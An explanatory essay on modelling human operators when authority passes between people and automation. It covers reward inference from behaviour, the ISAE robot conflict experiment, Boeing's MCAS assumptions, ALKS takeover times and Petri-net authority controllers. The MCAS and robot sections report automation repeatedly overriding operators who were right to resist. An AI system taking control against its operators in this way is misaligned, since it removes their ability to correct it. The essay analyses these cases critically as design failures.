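Operators adapt to the machine's policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation, so a model fitted under one policy may fail under another. The economist Robert Lucas made the same point about economic forecasting in 1976, arguing that statistical relationships measured under one government policy may not hold under a new one because people adjust to it.

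A simple model of overrides shows how the error arises. Let q be the probability, in the operator's opinion, that the machine is making a mistake. Let L be the cost of leaving a mistake uncorrected and c the cost of stepping in, both in units that absorb how consistently the operator chooses. The operator then overrides with probability

P(override) = 1 / (1 + e^−(qL − c))

Suppose the old machine is mistaken in 20 per cent of doubtful cases, the operators know this, and they override it in 73 per cent of those cases. This tells the designers that 0.2L − c = 1, and nothing more about L and c. An update then cuts the machine's mistakes to 2 per cent. Three pairs of costs that fit the old data equally well give very different predictions:

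| Cost of a mistake, L | Cost of stepping in, c | Overrides of the old machine | Overrides of the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 73% | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 31% |
| 20 | 3 | 73% | 7% |

A model that carried the old frequency forward would predict 73 per cent. That might be right for the first few days, until the operators notice that the machine has improved. The prediction therefore depends on the operators' beliefs about the machine as well as on the machine itself.

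Data from another machine with a different error rate would determine both L and c. Rawat and Rust argue more generally that models which only summarise behaviour can predict the effect of a new policy if past policies varied enough. If they did not, the analyst has to recover the preferences behind the behaviour. Denmark, for example, had long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax had varied little, so there was little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to calculate how buyers would respond to other rates.

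Designers of a new autopilot could similarly vary the old autopilot during testing, or try to infer the goals pilots will have when they use the new one. Inferring goals would be more useful for a machine unlike any earlier one, but it works only if designers can infer them from how pilots behave.

### Would unlimited observation help?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine cannot infer a person's goals from behaviour alone. They assume that the machine already knows the person's complete policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible state, so observing the person for longer would not help.

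A person can be modelled as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy.

At least three such pairs produce the same steering by the operator who continues after the alarm. In the first, R ranks the doorway above the motor and p plans well. In the second, R ranks the motor first, but p leaves out alarms that the operator fails to notice. In the third, R also ranks the motor first and p includes the alarm, but p continues whatever task is already under way.

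The first part of the proof shows that any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the person's policy π, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, its loss under some possible goal is at least half the worst possible loss.

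A planner that ignores its own goals is an absurd explanation, and scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three absurd pairs directly from π:

- The person wants nothing. R is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless.
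- The person wants exactly what they do. R is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do. The reward function is the negative of the previous one, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These pairs turn out to be about as simple as an explanation can be. Anyone who has a pair that fits can obtain π by running p on R, which takes only a few extra instructions. Anyone who has π can build an absurd pair with a few more. So for some small constants a and b,

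K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + b

Together these give K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b for every pair that fits, including the true one. Preferring simpler pairs therefore gives no substantial reason to choose the true pair over the absurd ones.

The problem also affects pairs that look sensible. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that reverses the reward function it receives and then applies p. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is identical, and the program for the second pair is barely longer. A modeller who prefers simpler programs therefore cannot tell whether an operator wants to protect the motor or wants to wreck it but plans badly.

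Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of each of the person's biases, which π does not contain. Their main conclusion does not depend on this conjecture, because simplicity already fails to identify the true pair if the absurd ones are equally simple.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. But designing a language to favour the true pair would require already knowing that pair. Another suggestion is to require the goal and the planner to be about equally complex. This excludes the three absurd pairs but not the reversed pair, whose two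 parts are about as complex as the originals.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem assumes that the machine can predict the person's behaviour perfectly, and limits only what it can infer about the reasons for that behaviour. To predict whether a pilot will take the controls in the next five seconds, in a situation like many it has recorded, an autopilot does not have to infer the pilot's goals. Centaur, for example, predicts choices in experiments without explicitly representing anyone's goals.

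Goals matter when a machine has to judge whether an action is a mistake, or when designers need predictions for conditions outside their data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction for the three models of behaviour that researchers use most, which treat people as perfectly or nearly rational. Ambiguity in the inferred reward function does no harm if a machine uses the function in the environment where the machine learned it, but may do harm in a new environment.

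To recover goals, a machine needs assumptions that do not come from observation. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, concern what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. For example, nearly everyone would assume that the robot's operator does not want to wreck the motor.

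*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that records alone are not always enough to determine the right action. Suppose two cases produce identical records but require different actions. Any procedure that uses only the records must behave the same way in both, so its probabilities of being right in the two cases add up to at most one. It will therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. The paper lists three remedies: reliable statements of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on which cases are possible.

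The robot could try the first remedy by asking the operator whether they heard the alarm. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, however, the answer is just more behaviour. It helps only if the robot also assumes, usually reasonably, that the operator is honest and remembers correctly.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes recording people on tasks whose goals are already known, and learning from the recordings how behaviour relates to goals. An airline could tell pilots in a simulator what to prioritise, record what they do, and use the results to infer what pilots are prioritising on other flights. This assumes that pilots pursue their own goals in the same way as assigned ones.

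Goal inference can work well when its assumptions are roughly right and data are plentiful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. Commuters who know their city probably choose fairly good routes, but operators in an unfamiliar emergency are less likely to choose well, and there are far fewer recordings of them.

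### How errors in a human model spread

Any model of how people decide will be misspecified, meaning that its assumptions do not include exactly how they behave. Designers therefore need to know whether a slightly wrong model will be slightly or very wrong about the goals it infers from a person's decisions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that either can happen.

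In the setting Hong and colleagues study, a machine uses an assumed model of how people behave given a goal parameter θ, such as where a pilot wants to land, and picks the value of θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the assumed and true probabilities of actions match and grows as they differ more.

Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to continuous actions, such as the position of a stick. For any set of recordings and any level of model error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that amount in every state, but whose inferred goal θ is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by adding a narrow spike of probability around each recorded action. The spikes are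 so narrow that they hardly change the overall behaviour, but they change which goal makes the recordings most likely.

Real biases are unlikely to line up with the recordings in this way. Hong and colleagues therefore add an assumption, called strong log-concavity, which rules such spikes out. Roughly, if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. They then prove that

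expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average model error

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. If c is 2 and the model error is 0.01, the typical error in θ is at most 0.1. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the guaranteed error in θ requires a model with a quarter of the error.

The assumption can fail in ordinary situations. In one small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Similarly, an operator might steer by hand for practice when there is plenty of time, use the automation when there is less, and steer by hand again when there is too little time to set up the automation.

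Hong and colleagues also work out the bound for two biases, false beliefs about how the environment responds and excessive concern with the near future. The guarantee for false beliefs is weak because it includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight a person gives to the next step relative to the present one. Their grid experiments use a γ of 0.98, which makes this factor 2,500.

Their experiments gave much better results than these guarantees require. In three grid layouts, simulated people chose between a distant goal worth 3 points and a nearer stopping place worth 1, with lava to avoid and a 30 per cent chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the model of the person produced small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

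The same was true in Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The machine had to infer the pad's position from the player's actions. Hong and colleagues simulated players who misjudged the engines' power and players who were still learning, and then recorded ten real people. The real players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect player and mixed in increasing amounts of the recorded behaviour. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the model became more like the real players.

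This is encouraging, but the test was favourable. The researchers combined the ten players into a single policy, so differences between people could not cause errors. The machine had to infer only one number. The models also improved by moving straight towards the true behaviour, which a design team cannot do because it does not know the true behaviour.

Skalse and Abate criticise the theory as well, objecting that two reward functions can be close in squared distance and still recommend very different behaviour, that real data rarely single out one best reward function, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity holds. Using a different measure of distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, they prove that even a tiny mistake about γ, or about how the person's environment responds to actions, can produce an error of about 0.5, which they describe as very large.

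The reason is easiest to see for γ. We can give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole sequence of moves, the added terms cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting state. The person therefore behaves the same way with or without these terms, so we cannot detect them from the behaviour. If the machine assumes a slightly different value γ′, the terms no longer cancel, and they leave a remainder of (γ − γ′) times a weighted sum of the values of Φ. However small the difference, a large enough Φ makes this remainder large.

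The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different problems. Hong and colleagues assume a few goal parameters with a single best answer, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones with enormous hidden terms. A machine that only determines which of three runways a pilot wants is closer to the favourable case than one that tries to learn everything the pilot cares about, with no restriction on the answer, which is closer to the unfavourable case.

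*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a favourable result, for people who are slightly mistaken about the objective or who act more or less randomly than the machine assumes. If some reward function close to the true one explains their behaviour, the inferred reward carries over to new environments about as well as their own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data. The result does not cover people who always choose the best action, because identifying the reward requires some randomness in their choices.

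### Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality

Most methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose good actions and make mistakes at random. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this assumption on simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism or an exaggerated sense of control over events. A simulated robot watched them act and estimated what they wanted.

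When the robot wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one case, a person walked to a nearby reward because a larger one lay beyond their planning horizon. The robot assumed that the person had considered both, and inferred that the distant reward could not be worth much more. A model could make the same error about an operator who misses an alarm, by assuming that the operator noticed it and judged it unimportant.

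The robot often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong. It also did better when it modelled short-sightedness with the wrong formula than when it assumed noisy rationality. This suggests that, for designers, knowing which kinds of mistake operators make matters more than measuring each one precisely.

A robot could learn more about a person's goals if the person was biased than if they were rational, provided it modelled the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, each with one of four sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the robot learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. After observing these drivers,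 the robot typically assigned the true preferences a probability of about 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a guess.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because nobody has independent access to a real person's goals. Researchers who ask people what they want have to assume that the answers are free of the biases under study. A team modelling operators' decisions has the same problem if it tries to check the inferred goals directly, but it can check the actions that the model predicts.

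## What goes wrong when authority changes without such a model?

A machine that changes authority without knowing how the operator will respond can give control to an operator who is not ready, take control from one who was right, or leave it unclear who has control, so that both act or neither does. These errors can happen even when designers never set out to model the operator, because they still make assumptions about what the operator will notice and do, and those assumptions may be wrong.

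### The failure cycle

Trouble often starts when authority changes unexpectedly for one side, such as when an operator suddenly takes over. Mercier and colleagues add that a machine may take over because the operator is about to hit an obstacle, or because the link to the operator has failed. Nobody is in control if an autopilot disconnects while the crew believe it is still flying the aircraft.

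An unexpected change in authority can start what Tessier and Dehais describe as a "vicious circle". The operator and machine enter an authority conflict, and the operator concentrates on resolving it to the point of attentional tunnelling, missing alarms and other information. This worsens the operator's situation awareness, so the machine's next action is unexpected too.

Suppose an autopilot levels off early because its mode has changed. The pilot dials in a new descent rate, but the autopilot levels off again. The harder the pilot concentrates on the descent rate, the less likely they are to read the small label that shows the mode.

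This example begins with an automation surprise, in which an automatic system does something its operator did not expect. The autopilot may be doing exactly what its designers intended. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay point out in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* that such surprises can lead to the crash of an airworthy aircraft when the crew keep working on a minor conflict, despite audible warnings, instead of switching to a more direct way of flying the path they want.

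Tessier and Dehais cite a report in which French accident investigators attribute more than 40 per cent of deaths in light aircraft crashes to attentional tunnelling. That figure is probably rough, since investigators must infer after a crash what the pilot was attending to, whereas an experiment can record it directly.

### The robot that drove home

Mercier, Tessier and Dehais staged an authority conflict between a ground robot and a remote operator at ISAE, the French aeronautical and space institute. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) describes the set-up most fully.

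The robot drove outdoors while the participant sat in a closed room and watched video from its camera. In supervised mode the robot steered itself, but any movement of the joystick gave the participant control until they let go. The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove to a search area, looked for a target, and then prompted the participant to take over and identify it. The target was a metal panel with a short message on each side. The participant had to bring the robot within 1.5 metres to read the messages.

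While the participant was steering, an experimenter triggered a fake low-battery fault. The robot switched to supervised mode and set off for its base by the shortest route. Three indicators on the screen changed:

- The battery icon turned from green to orange.
- The mode label flashed twice and changed from "manual" to "supervised".
- The display of the current mission stage changed to "back to base".

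The participants should have known what to do. According to Dehais and colleagues, they were defence staff who had operated robots before, and they had 20 minutes of training. The experimenters told them that the battery might run low, explained how the screen would show it, and instructed them to let the robot go home immediately. Each participant also practised handling the fault once.

In the 2010 account by Mercier and colleagues, 10 of 14 participants nevertheless persisted with the identification task. An eye tracker recorded which indicators each participant looked at during the conflict:

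| Indicators the participant looked at | Understood the conflict | Did not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery icon and at least one other | 4 | 0 |
| Mode label and "back to base", but not the battery icon | 0 | 2 |
| Only one of the three | 0 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 3 |

The four who understood took between 6 and 35 seconds. Nine of the other ten were still in conflict with the robot after 50 seconds. The tenth stopped after 29 seconds without understanding why the robot was leaving.

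Seven of the ten who persisted had looked at one or more of the indicators, so a failure to look does not fully explain why they persisted. The mode label and the mission stage show what the robot is doing, but only the battery icon shows why. A participant who saw only "supervised" might have taken it for a glitch and grabbed the joystick again. The table does not prove that looking at the right pair of indicators produced understanding, because participants who had already guessed what was wrong may have checked the battery icon to confirm it.

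The two accounts from 2012 give different figures from the 2010 account. Tessier and Dehais report that 9 of 13 participants persisted and that they had not seen the relevant information. Dehais and colleagues also give 9 of 13, and add that none of the nine looked at the battery icon. Neither explains the difference. Leaving out the one participant who had looked only at the battery icon would turn the earlier figures into the later ones, but that explanation is a guess.

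During the conflict, the participant and the robot could each take the steering from the other at any time. Whenever a participant released the joystick, the robot rolled away, and most participants took over again to bring it back to the target. Mercier and colleagues note that the robot kept to its plan without accounting for the conflict. The design relied on operators understanding the alerts and letting go if they could see them.

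The other measurements fit the failure cycle. During the conflict, the nine participants who persisted spent 95 per cent of their viewing time on the video, compared with 82 per cent for the other four. They looked at about three areas of the screen on average, while the others looked at nearly eight. Their heart rates were about 17 beats a minute above resting level, compared with 3 for the others.

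It is less clear that the conflict caused these differences. Before the battery fault, the four who understood were already looking at more of the screen and had lower heart rates while searching for and identifying the target. The attention of the other nine had been narrowing since the start of the mission. Dehais and colleagues argue that the task did not become visually harder when the fault occurred, so the further narrowing probably came from stress. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that continued identifying the target without a fault. Some people may concentrate more narrowly than others, and steering a robot close to a target may narrow anyone's attention over time.

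A study this small can show that trained operators may fail to act on alerts they have learned to recognise, but not how often this happens. Ten of the 14 participants failed, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate of about 45 to 88 per cent by Wilson's method. That range applies only to one fault on one screen, at a moment when the experimenters expected people to miss it. Dehais and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the single type of conflict. The result still refutes the assumption that displaying a reason is the same as informing the operator. In a follow-up experiment, most participants let go at once when the robot briefly replaced the video with a message.

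### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have to state their assumptions about pilots, because the seriousness of a fault depends on how the pilots respond. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined such assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The report concerns MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail.

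MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of the aircraft's two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS moved it again if the reading was still too high five seconds later. Authority over the stabiliser could therefore pass back and forth many times.

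In its safety assessment, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS operated when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately re-trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the control column, and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. These assumptions were consistent with the rules and guidance of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

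On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. The test moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier, but they received none of the alerts that a faulty sensor would have caused.

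In the real failures, the same false reading that activated MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Other alerts warned that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about airspeed and altitude. One crew also received a general caution alert. Three crews faced this combination:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several movements, used the cutout switches, turned the electric trim back on, then cut it off again when the problem returned | Landed |
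| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Used the trim switches against more than 20 movements in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered the first movement partly and the second fully, then apparently used the cutout switches, but seem to have restored the electric trim shortly before impact | Crashed, killing 157 people |

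The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed countered several trim movements before using the cutout switches, and the captain briefly turned the trim back on. Any single predicted response would have been wrong for at least two of the three crews.

The alerts may have contributed. The search robot's operators overlooked a few quiet changes on a screen, whereas the 737 crews had several urgent alerts that pointed to different problems. The crew that landed worked through three separate checklists. The NTSB cites research indicating that competing alerts can overload people mentally and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or prioritise badly. This is similar to the tunnelling stage of the failure cycle.

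The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing to consider how every alert that might accompany such a fault could affect pilots' recognition and response. Where necessary, Boeing should also be required to change the design, procedures or training to limit the harm if pilots departed from its assumptions. The NTSB recommended the same for manufacturers of other transport aircraft, and asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

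A rough calculation shows how much a safety assessment can depend on such an assumption. US certification guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. Suppose a major failure occurs as often as the guidance allows, and crews lose the aircraft in one case out of ten. The failure would then cause a crash once in a million hours, a thousand times the limit for catastrophic failures. To meet that limit, crews would have to save the aircraft 9,999 times out of 10,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that they can do so would take about 30,000 simulator trials without a single loss.

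The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and did not claim that the assumptions alone caused the crashes. It said that system design, training and pilots' previous experience also affect how people respond to failures. A design that acts on one faulty sensor is risky even if pilots usually respond well, but the assumption about pilots made that design look safer than it was.

### How long does a driver need?

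In both 737 accidents, a machine repeatedly took control from crews who were right to resist it. Automated cars more often risk the opposite error of giving control to a driver who is not ready. Automated lane keeping steers the car and controls its speed on motorway-type roads without the driver's help, but may have to return control when it reaches its limits. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page updated in May 2026, describes the system as in primary control until then.

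The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the rules for these systems as Regulation 157, which entered into force in January 2021. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Under the January 2023 version, the car must issue a "transition demand" when it needs the driver to take over, and must keep driving while it waits. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds of the demand. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins to stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately.

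The 10 seconds rest on an assumption about how quickly drivers respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 publications on the subject. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect as a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake movement of more than 10 per cent. It cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover cases from the literature, in which the mean times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

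Averages also hide the slowest drivers, because takeover times have a long upper tail. The review includes results from Li and colleagues for people who were reading when the request came. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79, and older drivers took 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, these figures imply that:

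| Drivers who were reading | Not yet responding after 7 seconds | Not yet responding after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | about 5% | about 0.8% |
| Older | about 8% | about 1.2% |

The percentages depend on the assumed shape of the tail, where there are few observations. If they are about right, 10 seconds is enough for most drivers to respond in some way, but a large fleet would still produce many late responses.

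Road data from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers, give shorter times. Liang and colleagues calculate an average mean of 1.14 seconds. These figures probably understate the time an ordinary driver needs, because manufacturers use trained test drivers whose job is to watch the road.

A driver's first input does not show that they have the situation under control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, studied the time drivers have left after they take over. In a simulator, 57 drivers each went through nine takeovers at 100 km/h. They did a memory task while the car drove itself, until a warning prompted them to take over and steer around a collision 7 seconds ahead.

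With the same 7 seconds, drivers in denser traffic braked harder, came closer to a collision, felt more at risk and were more likely to want extra time. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or how much time they wanted. Safety and comfort were best when drivers had about 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over.

Adding 5 to 6 seconds to the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives about 8 to 9 seconds, which is within the regulation's 10 seconds. For the older drivers who were reading, the total is about 9 to 10 seconds, and someone who took 6 seconds to respond would need 11 to 12 seconds.

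The experiment's design makes these totals uncertain. Every warning came 7 seconds before the obstacle, so only drivers who responded within 1 or 2 seconds had 5 to 6 seconds left. Those drivers may have been more alert or more skilful, so slower drivers might not do as well even if they had more time. The participants also knew that a warning would come within a minute of the car taking control. A driver who has been watching a film for an hour may be much less prepared.

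Giving every driver much more time would not necessarily help. Liang and colleagues conclude in their review that results improve as the time allowed rises above the driver's takeover time, but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a margin, which would require at least a partial model of the driver.

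Regulation 157 depends less on its assumption than Boeing's assessment did, because it also specifies what happens if the driver does nothing. For a planned event, such as the end of the road on which the system can operate, the car must be able to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At the maximum permitted speed of 130 km/h, stopping at the normal limit of 4 metres per second squared takes about 9 seconds. The driver therefore has at least 19 seconds between the demand and the event. For an unplanned event, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event, which may leave much less time. A driver who responds quickly but wrongly is still a danger, because an effective response ends the car's attempt to stop.

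### When preventing one error causes another

A car that keeps control until it detects that the driver is ready can protect an unready driver, but it can also block a driver who has seen a hazard that its sensors missed. Regulation 157 is meant to balance these risks. It lets drivers override the car by steering with enough force for long enough, and the threshold depends partly on whether the car detects that they are attentive. It also allows the car to reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This can prevent a crash, but if the detection is wrong, the car takes control from a driver who was steering correctly.

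To avoid that error, a machine has to allow for the possibility that its own information may be wrong, and the operator's behaviour can be evidence of this. On Lion Air 610, the crew repeatedly trimmed the nose back up. Crews have little reason to do this if the nose really is too high, so each correction was further evidence that the sensor was faulty. MCAS did not make this inference and kept responding to the false reading.

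Even a crude model of the crew could have used this evidence. Suppose that one high reading in 1,000 comes from a faulty sensor, and that crews trim the nose up 95 per cent of the time when the reading is false but only 10 per cent of the time when it is true. Each correction then multiplies the odds of a faulty sensor by 9.5, so the probability of a fault reaches about 46 per cent after three corrections and 89 per cent after four. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the corrections as independent, although a crew that misjudges the situation once will probably do so again. Twenty corrections would still be strong evidence of a fault under much less favourable assumptions.

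Uncertainty about who has control is a different problem, because the machine needs a model of what the operator believes as well as what they will do. The search robot displayed the correct mode throughout, but several participants looked at the label without understanding the conflict. One remedy is to make the operator accept control before the machine releases it. Under Regulation 157, a driver who switches the system off must be in control of the steering, for instance by holding the wheel. If the driver merely takes hold of the wheel after a transition demand, the car must also confirm that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are mainly looking at the road.

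This makes it less likely that nobody is driving, but a driver can look at the road without understanding why the car is handing over control. It also requires a machine that can keep driving until the person accepts. An autopilot that disconnects because it has lost reliable airspeed data may not be able to keep flying until the pilot takes over.

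## Can authority be managed by rules that leave the operator's mind out?

A system can use rules to decide who may use a control, and to detect when two agents are competing for it, without predicting what the operator will do. This works because the machine can observe the conflict, for example when two tasks use the same steering wheel. But someone still has to judge what the operator will notice and when taking control from the operator is justified, so the rules still tend to depend on assumptions about the operator.

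### Three grades of authority

Tessier and Dehais grade an agent's authority over a resource by what it allows the agent to do to a rival:

- With access, the agent can use the resource to pursue a goal, but may have to wait for the other agent to release it.
- With pre-emption, the agent can take the resource whenever it needs it, even from the other agent.
- With guaranteed control, an agent that has the resource cannot lose it to the other agent.

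An agent has guaranteed control whenever its rival lacks pre-emption. Mercier and colleagues therefore need only three levels for each agent (no access, access and pre-emption), and allow two agents to occupy six combinations of them. For a robot's steering, these are:

| Robot | Operator | Who can steer |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Pre-emption | Only the operator |
| Access | Pre-emption | The robot, until the operator takes over |
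| Access | Access | Whoever has the steering, until they release it |
| Pre-emption | Pre-emption | Either, since each can take it from the other indefinitely |
| Pre-emption | Access | The operator, until the robot takes over |
| Pre-emption | No access | Only the robot |

Tessier and Dehais call the third state cooperation and the fourth competition. The robot that drove home with a low battery was in competition with its operator. They count every state except cooperation as a potential conflict. Cooperation can also be dangerous, because a robot that has only access cannot take over if the operator faints while holding the joystick.

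### How a Petri net works

Mercier and colleagues write these rules as Petri nets, which are diagrams of systems that change in discrete steps. A circle, called a place, represents a condition, such as "the robot is steering". A dot in the circle, called a token, means that the condition currently holds. A bar, called a transition, represents a change. Arrows lead into the bar from the conditions the change requires and out of it to the conditions the change makes true.

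A transition can fire only when all its input places hold enough tokens. In the nets used here, the right event must also occur, such as a joystick movement. Firing removes tokens from the input places and puts tokens in the output places.

Suppose a net has three places, "wheel free", "robot steering" and "operator steering", and one token, which starts in "wheel free". When the robot starts driving, the token moves to "robot steering". The transition from "wheel free" to "operator steering" then cannot fire, because "wheel free" is empty. To let the operator override the robot, the designer has to add a transition from "robot steering" to "operator steering".

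The table of authority is also a Petri net, with six places and a single token. Each transition raises or lowers one agent's authority by one level. Writing the rules this way lets a computer work out every arrangement of tokens that the rules allow and check each one for problems.

### Who gets the steering wheel?

Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, in *Détection et résolution de conflits d'autorité dans un système homme-robot*, describe a controller that applies these rules while a robot is working. The planning software already records what each task requires and achieves, so the controller can use the robot's plan to link tasks and requirements into a graph. To reach a waypoint, for example, the robot needs its navigation task, which needs energy, information about position, the steering wheel and a safe distance from obstacles. Mercier and colleagues call all of these "resources", including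 the task, the goal and the safe distance. If one disappears, everything that depends on it fails too.

Every resource has a copy of the same small Petri net, which records whether the resource exists and how many tasks are using it. The designers therefore have to search only one net for undesirable states. They found two kinds:

- In a destruction conflict, a task is using a resource that no longer exists, because a part has failed or someone has violated a constraint.
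- In a pre-emption conflict, two tasks are using a resource that only one can use at a time.

Suppose the robot is driving itself to a waypoint. It has access to the steering wheel, and the operator has pre-emption. The operator then moves the joystick without warning, and the controller responds in four steps:

1. It adds a manual navigation task to the graph. The task leads to a goal for the operator, but the controller does not know what that goal is.
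2. It detects that both navigation tasks are now using the wheel, which is a pre-emption conflict.
3. It follows the links from the wheel to find which tasks and goals the conflict affects, and looks up each agent's authority over them.
4. It asks the planner for a plan that serves both agents' goals without changing anyone's authority. Since the operator has priority, the plan has to include manual navigation. One solution is to let the operator steer and to resume the drive to the waypoint once the operator releases the joystick.

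The planner first looks for a plan that meets every goal without changing who has authority over the wheel or any other resource. If it finds none, it may change that authority, which gives it more plans to choose from. If it still finds none, it has to give up one or more goals. Keeping the existing authority where possible should spare the operator some surprises.

The operator's goal appears in the graph as a blank, so the controller can replan without working out why the operator took over. The new plan can have the robot wait for the operator to release the joystick, but the robot cannot estimate how long that will take or help the operator reach the goal.

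### Taking the steering back

An operator steering by hand may drive too close to an obstacle. In the graph, the safe distance disappears while a task still depends on it, which is a destruction conflict. Mercier and colleagues describe a solution in which the steering is urgently given back to the robot. The robot's authority rises from access to pre-emption, and then the operator's falls from pre-emption to access. An emergency navigation task can then control the steering and move the robot away. Unlike ordinary navigation, this task does not require a safe distance, because its purpose is to restore one.

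The robot then releases the wheel, and the operator can steer again. But according to the French paper, the authority relationship stays as it was during the emergency, so the robot can still pre-empt the operator and the operator can no longer pre-empt the robot. Mercier and colleagues call the robot's gain temporary in their English account. If the robot keeps its authority, an operator who has only access cannot stop it from driving into something its sensors have missed. The controller would then need another rule for returning the operator's authority, perhaps after the robot has kept a safe distance for some time.

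The robot doesn't need to model why the operator came too close, so its behaviour is easy to predict. But it would respond the same way to an operator who had stopped paying attention and to one who was deliberately approaching a target to read it.

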